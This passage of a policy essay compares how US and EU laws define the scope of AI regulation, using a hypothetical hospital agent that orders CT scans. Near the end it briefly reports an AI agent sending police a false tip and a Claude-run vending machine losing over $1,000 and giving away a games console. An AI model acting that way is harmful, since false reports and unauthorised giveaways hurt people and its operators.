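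One comment to the CPPA made a legal argument for the narrower test, objecting that the legislature had let the agency regulate automated decisions, while the broader draft would also have regulated human ones. But the narrower test leaves out most advice. If a qualified doctor really analyses each of version C's suggestions, the agent is not covered, even if it changes many of the doctor's decisions.

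California's definition avoids one weakness of method tests. When the CPPA removed a separate definition of AI, a commenter feared that companies would escape the rules by claiming their software was AI, not automated decision-making technology. The agency replied that the rules cover any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making, whether or not it uses AI.

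Colorado kept a broader test and reduced the duties instead. The state postponed its 2024 AI Act from February to June 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the act took effect. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) describes the new law as lighter but still broadly applicable. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields such as employment, lending and health care. The technology's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending or limiting the options.

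Under these definitions, the law would probably cover versions B, C and D of the hospital agent. Version A might be excluded as a tool that people use solely to route or present information for human review. The law also applies to component makers. The nodule detector's maker would count as a developer if it marketed the detector for use in such an agent, but not if a hospital connected the detector without the maker's knowledge.

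Neither state has a compliance record yet. California's regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for automated decisions. Colorado's law is due to start the same day if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that a court challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

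### Who judges the influence

Suppose a health law borrowed each of these four tests, and two hospitals used version C. In the careful hospital, doctors compare each suggestion with the radiologist's report and change some, while in the hurried one they click "confirm" almost every time.

| Test | Careful hospital | Hurried hospital |
|---|---|---|
| New York: outweighs every other criterion, or is the only one, or overrules the rest | Probably not covered | Covered |
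| SCHUFA: the decision-maker draws strongly on it | Probably not covered | Covered |
| California: no qualified person analyses the output | Not covered | Covered |
| Colorado: affects the outcome and is more than a minimal factor | Covered | Covered |

As written, all four tests cover the hurried hospital, so a nominal human reviewer should not remove the agent from oversight. In practice, the hospital would be the first to judge whether it was covered. It could cite a policy that requires doctors to check every suggestion, and only someone who watched the doctors or studied their decisions could show that they did not. Under the New York and California tests, the hospital would also avoid the law's duties if it decided it was not covered.

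National Law Review tells businesses that they can avoid California's "burdensome compliance activities" if they have sufficient human involvement. Some businesses will follow this sound legal advice by giving reviewers enough time and authority, but others will find it cheaper to add a confirmation button. The EU's AI Act raises a similar problem because it exempts certain systems that do not materially influence decisions.

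How well New York's penalties deter employers from skipping a bias audit depends heavily on the chance of detection. Suppose an audit costs $20,000. An employer that skipped it for 30 days could be fined up to $44,000 ($500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29). If the employer cared only about these sums, it would pay for the audit if it thought the chance of the full fine was above about 45%. Over a year, the maximum fine would be nearly $550,000 and the break-even chance about 4%. But an employer that can plausibly argue that its tool is outside the law may expect a chance well below 4%. Publishing an audit can also expose an employer to discrimination claims, which may cost more than the fines.

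The low number of audits in New York is consistent with the prediction that few organisations would report that their systems have a large influence when they judge those systems themselves. It does not prove the prediction, because many employers may have had nothing to report.

Minimum conditions for human review are the main remedy in use, and Colorado's are stricter than California's. In Colorado, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and know the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The legal effect differs too. People in Colorado can request such a review after an adverse decision, to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, but providing the review does not exempt the system from the law, so a business gains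 much less by pretending to provide one.

Even careful reviewers may not judge independently. The physicians in the dermatology trial described earlier would probably have met California's conditions, yet they usually gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Conditions like these can rule out reviewers who do nothing, but meeting them does not prove that the software has little influence.

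Colorado's ban on defaulting to the system's output comes closer to testing influence. But reviewers' agreement with the system would not by itself prove a breach, because the system may usually be right. An auditor could learn more by giving reviewers old cases in which the system's suggestions contain known errors and counting how many of those errors they correct.

Colorado requires businesses that use covered systems to keep compliance records for three years. A business that has decided its system is not covered will see no reason to keep them, so the evidence may be missing when that decision is wrong. Lawmakers could require any business that uses scoring or recommending software in a listed field, but considers itself exempt, to file a short statement explaining why and reporting how often its staff depart from the software's output. Researchers who found no audit could then check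 the stated reason, and regulators could use the statements to decide which hospitals or employers to visit first.

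## How telecoms, medicine and finance have classified by method or by function

The hiring and automated-decision laws are too new to show how well a scope definition works over time. US telephone, drug and securities regulators have applied theirs for decades, often to products that nobody had imagined when Congress or an agency wrote them.

### What a computer does to a message

In the 1960s telephone companies began to run their networks with computers, and other firms began to sell computing over telephone lines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated telephone companies as common carriers, which must serve everyone on published terms. It did not want to regulate the computer industry that way, so it had to separate communication from data processing.

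Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, describes the first attempt, later known as Computer I, as a technological division between computers that ran the network and computers that people interacted with at the end of a phone line. Some services did both, and in 1971 the FCC labelled these "hybrids" and classified each one individually by its main purpose. A hybrid counted as communication if it mainly switched messages, but not if the switching was incidental to data processing. According to the online *History of Computer Communications*, the regulatory issues generally seemed settled, except for the hybrids.

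Hybrids of communications and data processing soon became common. In the mid-1970s AT&T, then the dominant telephone company, wanted to offer a terminal called Dataspeed 40/4 that could store and edit data as well as send it. FCC staff considered it data processing and rejected AT&T's plan, but the commissioners overruled them. According to The IT Law Wiki, technical change made the Computer I rules nearly obsolete while the FCC was still putting them into effect.

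In 1980 the FCC replaced its earlier categories with two that depended on what the computer did to the customer's information. A basic service, such as a phone call, moved the information without changing it. An enhanced service processed its content, code or format, gave the customer different information, or let the customer interact with stored information. Voicemail counted as enhanced because the network stored the message. Basic services remained subject to common-carrier rules, and the FCC left enhanced services largely alone.

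This method test worked. A firm that sold access to a database could tell from its own product that it was an enhanced provider, without waiting for the FCC to weigh its main purpose. In Computer III, in the 1980s, the FCC changed some of the duties that came with the categories but kept the categories themselves. When internet access became a business in the 1990s, it fitted the enhanced category. Cannon, who worked at the FCC, concludes that the three inquiries contributed to the internet's success.

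The definition was only part of the reason for this success. The FCC also made telephone companies sell transmission to competitors on the same terms as to their own enhanced-service businesses, so a small internet provider could rent the lines it needed. Without that duty, a clear definition might have achieved much less. Cheap personal computers helped too, and there is no way to test what would have happened in the 1980s under a different rule.

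### Why broadband kept changing category

In 1996 Congress wrote a very similar distinction into statute. Basic services became "telecommunications services", and enhanced services became "information services", as Esbin, a telecoms lawyer and former FCC official, explains.

AT&T tried to exploit the line by playing advertisements to people who used its prepaid calling cards. It argued that the stored advertisement turned the phone call into an information service, exempt from certain charges. The FCC rejected the argument in 2005. AT&T had a reason to add processing because processing took a telephone service out of regulation. Device law creates the opposite incentive, since image analysis brings medical software into regulation, which gives an agent's maker a reason to move that analysis elsewhere.

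Broadband was a harder case than calling cards because it did combine the two functions. A broadband company carries data, but also looks up the numerical address behind each website's name and may provide email. In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as a single information service. The Supreme Court upheld that decision 6–3 in *Brand X* (2005).

The justices disagreed about whether a cable company "offers" transmission when it sells it as part of a package. The majority compared the company to a car dealer, who offers cars but does not separately offer engines. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared it to a pizzeria, which plainly offers delivery even though the customer is buying a pizza. The same question arises when one company sells the hospital agent with its nodule detector. Under the majority's approach, they may be one product that analyses images, while under Scalia's they are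 two products, and only the detector analyses images.

The majority did not have to decide which reading was best, because under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The FCC could therefore change its mind. It reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that in 2018 and restored it in 2024. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* recounts that the same appeals court found both the 2015 reading and its opposite reasonable.

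The Supreme Court abolished *Chevron* deference in June 2024. On 2 January 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that broadband companies offer only an information service. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concludes that the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acts.

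The FCC had argued that a company provides an information service only if it processes or retrieves the information itself. The court answered that offering customers the capability to do so is enough, even when other companies store the information. By similar logic, a law on software that "offers the capability to analyse images" would cover an agent that calls someone else's detector. Lawmakers who choose the verb carefully can therefore write a method test that covers orchestration, although the same wording might also cover a web browser.

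Broadband technology changed much less between 2015 and 2025 than its legal category did. The category switched when the presidency changed hands, and the underlying dispute was about net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should not block or slow some websites to favour others. That dispute concerns a company's power over what its customers can reach, but the statute made the answer depend on processing, so lawyers debated for twenty years whether looking up a web address counts as processing.

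The label also determined how heavily a service was regulated. *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC's "Net Neutrality" Order* (2025), by Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented the wireless industry, contrasts a "light-touch" regime for information services with a much more expansive one for telecommunications. Because so much depended on the classification, neither side had a reason to accept defeat. The industry groups that won predicted more investment and competition, while the consumer group Public Knowledge, in *Sixth Circuit Ruling on FCC Authority Threatens Consumer Protections and Open Internet*, called the ruling a major setback for consumers. State net neutrality laws remain in effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*.

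The end of *Chevron* also affects the FDA. If a maker challenged the agency's view that a single recommendation "directs" a doctor, the court would decide for itself what the statute means.

### How a product works in the body

US law defines drugs and devices by the same medical purposes and distinguishes them partly by mechanism. According to Quimbee's *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. Food and Drug Administration*, a device does not achieve its purpose through chemical action in the body or by being metabolised. The clause on chemical action dates from 1976. Under this definition, aspirin is a drug and an artificial hip is a device, and most products are just as easy to classify.

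Genus Medical Technologies makes Vanilla SilQ, a barium sulphate drink that makes the gut visible on X-rays. Barium does this by blocking the rays, and Genus argued that no chemical action or metabolism was involved. The FDA acknowledged that the product appeared to meet the device definition but regulated it as a drug, because it believed it could choose whenever a product met both definitions. Koblitz (2021), one of Genus's lawyers, dates that claim to about 1997 in *D.C. Circuit Corrects FDA's Abuse of Discretion in Drug vs. Device Determination*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Genus Scores Win in FDA Battle Over Classification of Product* (2021), Genus expected to spend about $60,000 to get the product cleared as a device and about $500,000 to get it approved as a drug.

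In April 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the company in *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, holding that if a product meets the device definition, the FDA must regulate it as a device. Almost every device also meets the broader drug definition, so under the FDA's reading the agency could have ignored the device definition's clause on chemical action whenever it liked. Hogan Lovells' *Federal court limits FDA discretion in drug vs. device classification* adds that the FDA had made no factual findings about the company's product, Vanilla SilQ, beyond its diagnostic use.

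The method test gave Genus, a small company, a way to defeat the agency's preference on a factual question, how barium works, which is what defenders of formal rules hope such rules will do. An influence test would not have helped the company, because a contrast agent has the same effect on a diagnosis whether it is classified as a drug or a device.

Four months later the FDA announced that it would start moving some products from drug to device regulation (Craven, 2021, *After court defeat, FDA shifts to regulating some drugs as devices*). But in December 2022 Congress passed a law that deems all contrast agents to be drugs. The ruling had protected Genus's classification for about 20 months. Congress left the general test alone and named a few exceptions, which was easier than writing a new definition. It could do the same for medical AI agents, but it would have to describe them well enough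 that makers could not avoid the rule by calling their product a workflow.

A mistake at this boundary is also less serious than one under the four criteria. A contrast agent on the wrong side still gets an FDA review, though of the wrong kind, while an AI agent that falls outside the device definition gets none.

### Prescribing software in Europe

EU law has a similar clause on mechanism. A medical device must not achieve its main action in or on the human body by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means. A French case raised the question of whether a device therefore had to act on the body at all.

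France required state approval for the software that doctors use to write prescriptions. EU Law Radar's *Case C-329/16, SNITEM* explains that the aim was partly to save money, for example by making the software show doctors cheaper generic medicines. Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, objected together with Philips France, which sold a program that used patients' data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. They argued that such software was a medical device, which would mean that a product with the EU's CE mark could be sold without separate French approval.

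The EU's Court of Justice agreed in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* that the software was a device with respect to that function, even though it did not act directly in or on the body. According to Lexgo's *Court of Justice finds prescription support software to be a medical device*, the Court held that lawmakers meant to focus on the purpose of software, not on how it produces an effect. Software that only archives, compiles or transmits data does not have a medical purpose.

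Under this approach, version A of the hospital agent would probably not be a device, because it only forwards a result. Versions B, C and D would be much more likely to count as devices, because each uses one patient's data to work out what should happen next. It would not matter that a separate program had measured the nodule.

The Court's test still depends on intended use, not influence. The Court did not examine how often doctors followed the program's warnings. In their analysis of the case, Minssen, Mimler and Mak stress that the intended purpose must fall within the medical purposes listed in the legislation. The legislation might therefore not cover a general office assistant that doctors used to check doses, however much they relied on it.

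The industry wanted to be regulated because device status, although it brought duties, protected companies from a national approval scheme they disliked more. US makers of medical agents might also want device status if many states imposed their own rules, because federal device law overrides some state requirements.

### Orange groves and economic reality

Securities law uses a much more open test. In the 1940s a Florida company sold plots in an orange grove and offered to manage them for the buyers. On paper the buyers bought land, but in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946) the Supreme Court held that they had bought an investment contract, a type of security that the company should have registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

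The Supreme Court later told judges applying the test to disregard form and look at economic reality. The test has lasted 80 years because it does not name particular assets, and judges have since used it to find investment contracts in sales of payphones, whiskey casks, cattle embryos and digital tokens.

The weakness of the *Howey* test is that people cannot always predict its result. In 2023 two judges of the same New York court disagreed about crypto tokens that the public had bought on exchanges. In *Ripple*, one judge treated those sales differently from direct sales to institutions, and in *Terraform*, the other rejected the distinction. Coinbase, a large US crypto company, had used an industry questionnaire that turned *Howey* into yes-or-no questions, but the SEC still sued it in June 2023 over tokens that Coinbase believed were not securities.

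### Coinbase Wallet

Coinbase Wallet, one part of that lawsuit, is the closest match to an orchestrating agent in any of these fields. The program keeps the secret key to a user's crypto assets on the user's own device, so Coinbase cannot move the assets. It also connected users to trading venues run by others and compared their prices. Until at least March 2023, Coinbase charged 1% of each trade. The venues did the trading, much as the hospital agent's tools do the analysis.

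The SEC argued that this made Coinbase a broker, which the law defines as someone in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". Courts decide this from all the circumstances. They consider, among other things, whether a firm handles customers' money, gives advice, takes or routes orders, and earns a commission. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc. et al*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the claim about Wallet on 27 March 2024:

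| What the SEC alleged | Why the judge found it insufficient | Nearest equivalent in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet compared prices at different venues | Providing prices is not a recommendation | Version B lists options |
| Wallet routed orders to venues | The user controlled the assets and made every decision | The agent sends a request to a tool |
| Coinbase took 1% of each trade | A commission alone does not make a firm a broker | The maker charges the hospital per patient |

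Version D would fare worse under this reasoning. The judge contrasted Wallet with an earlier case in which a firm had exercised discretion and given instructions on price and volume. An agent that decides on a scan and orders it is much more like that firm. Wallet's users also already knew what they wanted to trade, whereas a doctor who asks the hospital agent to follow up a CT scan has not yet chosen the next step.

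The same ruling shows that organising other people's work can bring a company under the law. Coinbase ran a staking programme, in which customers earned rewards for locking up their crypto assets to help verify transactions. It said that its role was only "ministerial", or clerical. The SEC alleged that Coinbase pooled the customers' assets, ran the software, hired outside firms to do some of the verification and promoted the returns. The judge disagreed with Coinbase, writing that technical work can also be managerial, and allowed the claim to proceed. On the alleged facts, Coinbase controlled the assets and customers relied on its choices, even though separate companies did some of the verification.

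The Wallet ruling is a limited precedent. The judge considered only what the SEC had alleged, so she had no evidence on how often users took the first price they saw. She treated the user's formal control as decisive, whereas the EU's court in the SCHUFA case gave more weight to what lenders did in practice than to their formal decision. No appeals court reviewed her conclusion, because the SEC dropped the rest of the case in February 2025.

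### The SEC's position in 2026

The SEC's staff has since gone further in Coinbase's direction. The SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026), issued on 13 April, covers software that turns a user's chosen trade into commands for a blockchain, the shared ledger that records crypto trades. The staff will not object if the provider operates without registering as a broker, provided that it meets twelve conditions. Several of them limit the software's influence:

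- Users must be able to change any default settings.
- If the software displays only one route for a trade, users must be able to see the others.
- It may sort routes by objective factors such as price or speed, but may not call one the "best price" or "most reliable".
- The provider may not recommend investments, hold users' assets, execute trades or route orders.

The SEC's staff draws the line in nearly the same place as the FDA, between listing options and recommending one. But the staff would allow a single route on the screen if the others were a click away, while the FDA generally expects a list. Neither agency has shown that its version leaves people freer, and in the sepsis trial described earlier, a list influenced doctors at least as much as a single recommendation.

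Two other conditions could be adapted for medicine. The first allows the provider to charge a fixed fee, but the fee must not depend on the product, route or venue, and only the user may pay it. With a fee of 1%, a $5,000 trade earns the provider $50 whichever venue the user picks. The staff thus allows a fee per trade, which courts treat as one sign of a broker, but removes the incentive to steer users. An equivalent rule for the hospital agent would forbid its maker from earning more when the agent suggests a scan. An inspector could check compliance by reading the contracts, without measuring how doctors respond.

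The second is a method test. The software may prepare instructions and display market data only by using objective, verifiable parameters that the provider has disclosed in advance. A formula that sorts venues by price would pass, but a language model that picks a venue after reading about the user's situation probably would not, because nobody could state beforehand which parameters it would use. An orchestrating agent would therefore have trouble qualifying even if it left every decision to the user.

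The staff's position has no legal force and lapses after five years unless the Commission acts. Carlton Fields' *SEC Staff Clarifies Broker-Dealer Status of Self-Custody Wallet Interface Providers* (2026) describes it as another reversal of policy set under the previous chairman, Gary Gensler. SIFMA's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026), a comment from the trade group for brokers, banks and asset managers, calls it a major change in the meaning of "broker" and asks for formal rulemaking. SIFMA's members compete with these interfaces, but its warning about data is fair, because providers that don't register remain outside the SEC's surveillance and the agency may learn of harm only afterwards. The FDA has the same problem with software under enforcement discretion.

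The statement does not mention AI. In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman how brokers' duties apply when AI agents trade or give advice, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

### Comparing the cases

| Definition | Kind of test | How long it lasted | What strained or broke it | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
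| Communication or data processing (1971) | Method, with hybrids judged by main purpose | 9 years | Machines that did both | Independent computing firms |
| Basic or enhanced service (1980) | Method | 22 years until the cable decision; the 1996 version is still law | Broadband, which combined both | Online services and early internet providers; since 2025, broadband companies |
| Drug or device (1976) | Intended use, then method | 50 years, with exceptions since 2022 | Contrast agents | Genus, for about 20 months |
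| EU medical software (*Snitem*, 2017) | Intended use | 9 years so far | No comparable challenge yet | Makers of prescribing software |
| Investment contract (*Howey*, 1946) | Functional and open | 80 years | Crypto tokens strained it | Investors, at the price of more lawsuits |
| Broker, as applied to Wallet (2024) | Functional, with many factors | 2 years so far | No higher court has tested it | Makers of trading interfaces |

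A definition's age is only a rough guide to its quality. *Howey* may have survived partly because it is vague enough for judges to disagree about it without anyone rewriting it. The basic and enhanced categories stayed in statute long after people stopped agreeing on how they applied to broadband. The 1980 definition was most useful when a typical product fell clearly on one side of it, but an agent whose tools vary from one hospital to the next will seldom do so.

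The winners also differ in ways the kind of test does not explain. Method tests helped internet start-ups in the 1980s and 1990s and large broadband companies in 2025. Philips gained from falling within a definition, and Coinbase from falling outside one. In each case the result depended on which rules would have applied under the other classification.

Six definitions from three fields are too few to establish a general pattern, and they are not a random sample, because they became famous through disputes. A definition that everyone understands produces few lawsuits and little commentary, so a history built from court cases probably makes both kinds of test look more troublesome than they are. Some errors are also harder to undo than others. A court can order a company to repay an investor, and the FCC can revise a broadband rule, but a better definition may come too late for a patient whose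 cancer the hospital agent missed.

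## How AI laws written around models and systems apply to agents

Regulators of telephones, drugs and securities had to fit software into older categories. The EU wrote its AI Act, in force since August 2024, specifically for AI, but drafted most of it before agents were widely used. The Act defines its scope separately for AI systems, high-risk systems and the models inside them, so an agent can meet one definition but not another.

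### When orchestration counts as AI

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The first quoted phrase is about how the system computes, and the second looks like a test of what it influences. But the second excludes very little, because the outputs only have to be capable of influencing something, and even a result forwarded to a doctor's screen can do that. Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends mostly on whether it infers how to generate its outputs.

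An agent built around a language model easily meets the definition, because the model works out which tool to call or what to write. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents satisfy every element of the definition. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says more cautiously that most agents do. All four versions of the hospital agent would qualify.

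The fixed workflow, a script that always runs the nodule detector and the risk calculator and orders a CT whenever the score reaches 6%, might fall outside the Act, even though it orders the same scan for the same patient as version D. The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines exclude four kinds of software from the definition of an AI system: some programs for mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (such as traditional chess programs) and simple prediction (such as forecasting from an average). Basic data processing means following fixed human instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling, which describes the script well.

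Whether the Act applies depends on what counts as the system. The detector learned from examples, so it infers, and a company that sold the script and the detector as one product would be selling an AI system. If different companies sold them, the script's maker could argue that the script only passes values along. A maker could also replace the language model with a script to escape the Act. This would make the software safer by removing the model's unpredictable choices, but the software would still place orders.

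### Two routes to high-risk status

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), makers of these systems must manage risks, write detailed technical documentation, have each system's conformity assessed and register it in an EU database, among other duties.

A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is under product law, which includes the rules on medical devices. The system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and essential services.

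The product route would apply to the hospital agent. Under the EU court's ruling on prescribing software, versions B, C and D are probably medical devices and version A probably is not. EU device rules generally require an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so B, C and D would probably be high-risk.

The position is less clear if a company sells an agent as a component of another product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, treat a component as a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure may endanger people or property. For example, software that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it counts if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating does not count,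 because its failure would leave people cold or with a higher bill.

The failure test resembles an influence test that also accounts for the stakes, and makers have less control over its result than over a stated purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, aims to narrow the definition of a safety component. Under its preamble, systems intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience have no "safety function". Makers could describe almost any orchestrating agent in those terms.

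The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, partly because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies. The duties will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. There is therefore no compliance record for these rules yet. The guidelines are still a draft, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

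### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The maker must intend the system to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
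- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

According to Data Protection Report, the draft guidelines treat these four conditions as exhaustive and interpret them narrowly. A maker whose system meets one does not also have to prove that the system poses little risk. This makes the exemption a fairly precise influence test, because in practice nobody has to measure "materially influencing", only check whether the system's task fits one of the four descriptions.

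The exemption does not apply to the product route, so it would not help the hospital agent in its present job. But the Annex III list includes emergency patient triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Suppose a hospital used the same design for that, with one program reading a patient's scan and another estimating the patient's risk:

| Version | Best argument for an exemption | Likely result, leaving profiling aside |
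|---|---|---|
| A: forwards the scan result to a nurse | Narrow procedural task | Exempt only if forwarding is separate from the assessment |
| B: lists priority levels that might fit | Preparatory task | Doubtful, because the list already assesses the patient |
| C: names one priority level | None | High-risk |
| D: puts the patient in the queue | None | High-risk |

The conditions about completed human work do not apply, because the agent acts before the nurse decides anything. They might apply to an agent that checked the nurse's decisions afterwards.

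A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their health. All four versions send patient details to a program that predicts the patient's risk, so Version A would probably lose the exemption too, even though it never shows the nurse the score. The profiling rule depends on what the software computes, and it overrides an exemption based on what the software influences.

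Under the draft EU guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system" as high-risk, although it may help to show that a task is preparatory. The maker of version D could not avoid this classification by adding a confirmation button. In California, by contrast, a business can leave the scope of the state's rules on automated decisions by giving a qualified person real control.

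Makers still judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, as New York employers do under the city's hiring law. But an EU maker must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can examine systems that makers have classified as not high-risk. The documented reasons are similar to the short statement that could make New York's missing audits easier to interpret. If somebody checks these records, it should be harder to claim an exemption dishonestly.

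A small difference in what an AI system does can determine whether it is performing a narrow procedural task. A system that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and skills may be performing one, but a system that works out the necessary skills from a general description of the job is not. In orchestration, a system often makes the same move from passing on values that a person chose to choosing them itself.

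### Treating an agent and its tools as one system

The draft guidelines also address products that are split into several AI systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these count as a single system if they form a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This applies to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields describes a limited exception for components that are genuinely separable, do only procedural or preparatory work, and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

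The EU draft guards against splitting much more strongly than the FDA does. In the US, a cleared detector's written result can count as ordinary medical information, so the agent that uses it may fall outside device law. Under the EU draft, the triage agent and its tools would be assessed together, regardless of which of them did the analysis. The principle covers combinations of AI systems, so it might still be hard to apply when one part is a script that the Commission does not consider an AI system.

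If the parts are treated as one system, someone has to be responsible for the whole. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or has it developed. A hospital that connected a general office agent to its triage queue could take on these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, since the July amendment, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

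The makers of individual tools may have much lighter legal duties. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many of them are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, and that the Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from them. So the hospital could be legally responsible for a combination it doesn't fully understand.

The provider of the office agent cannot rely on a disclaimer alone. In the European Commission's view, if a company presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote them. Nannini and colleagues say that companies selling general agent platforms must either restrict what customers do, both by contract and technically, or design for the strictest rules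 that might foreseeably apply.

### Counting the computing power used in training

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and are used in most agents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic calculations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and tampering.

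Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, four times the threshold. Another firm builds an agent on it by writing instructions and connecting tools. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat a firm that modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation:

4 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

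The agent firm does no training, so it takes on no model duties. If it fine-tuned the model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, that would be only 2.5% of the computation originally used to train the model, far below the threshold. To cross the threshold, the firm would have to use more computation than the amount at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

This result is the same whatever the firm lets the agent do, whether that is reading one doctor's calendar or ordering scans in a hundred hospitals. If an agent with the same ordering rights ran on a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the presumption would not apply. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) similarly argues that a very advanced model that only generates text has no agency, while an older and smaller one can be highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can write to a database.

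The model rules partly address agents. Nannini and colleagues note that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission decides whether to designate it as a systemic risk. The voluntary code of practice for these models also calls for tests in which the model has tools. But the model's provider cannot test every combination of tools that hospitals might later connect.

The agent firm does have duties as the provider of a system. It must not sell an agent that uses prohibited forms of manipulation or exploits people's vulnerabilities. It must make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it, and support its staff's understanding of AI. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a firm whose agent is high-risk will also have to manage the agent's risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and meet requirements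 for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It will need the model provider's documentation so that it can account for the model's known limitations.

The gap in the model rules therefore matters little for a high-risk medical agent, since the system rules would cover it. It matters more for an agent with a harmless stated purpose and wide access to other people's websites. The agent that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip took a consequential action, but general web browsing is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

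### A US definition based on training data

The US Department of Health and Human Services' HTI-1 rule, which covers health record software that developers submit for federal certification, defines medical decision software by how its algorithms were developed. Under the rule, a predictive decision support intervention is technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data, and that produces an output such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. Since January 2025, developers who supply such tools as part of certified software have had to give users information about how the tools were built and tested.

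This is a broad method test. It applies regardless of the model's size or whether the model reads images. The Brock risk calculator appears to qualify because McWilliams and colleagues estimated its weights from patients' data, even though a person can work through the formula by hand. The 6% cut-off in the screening protocol would not qualify by itself if experts chose it. All four versions of the hospital agent fit the definition because they all use a language model and the calculator. But the agent's makers would have duties under the rule only if they supplied it as part of certified software.

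In December 2025 the department proposed removing the rule's "model card" requirements, which are the main reason the definition matters. Developers need to check whether that proposal is final before relying on the 2025 duties.

### What should the law look at?

Four papers from 2026 disagree about how well laws like these suit agents. Gardhouse and colleagues object to law centred on "artifacts", meaning separate models and systems whose risks regulators can assess before sale. They argue that an agent's risks depend on where it works, which tools it can use and what permissions it has, all of which can change afterwards. In one of their examples, Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a games console. The example shows why a test in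 one place may not be enough, although two sites are too few to establish how common such reversals are.

They conclude that the main problem is how well the Act's duties fit agents, not the Act's scope. This is an important challenge to the debate about method and influence, because a better scope definition would bring more agents under the Act, but the law might still require a single assessment of something that keeps changing. Enforcement also needs staff, and watching how agents behave in use takes far more effort than reading documents. The EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff for all its work in late 2025.

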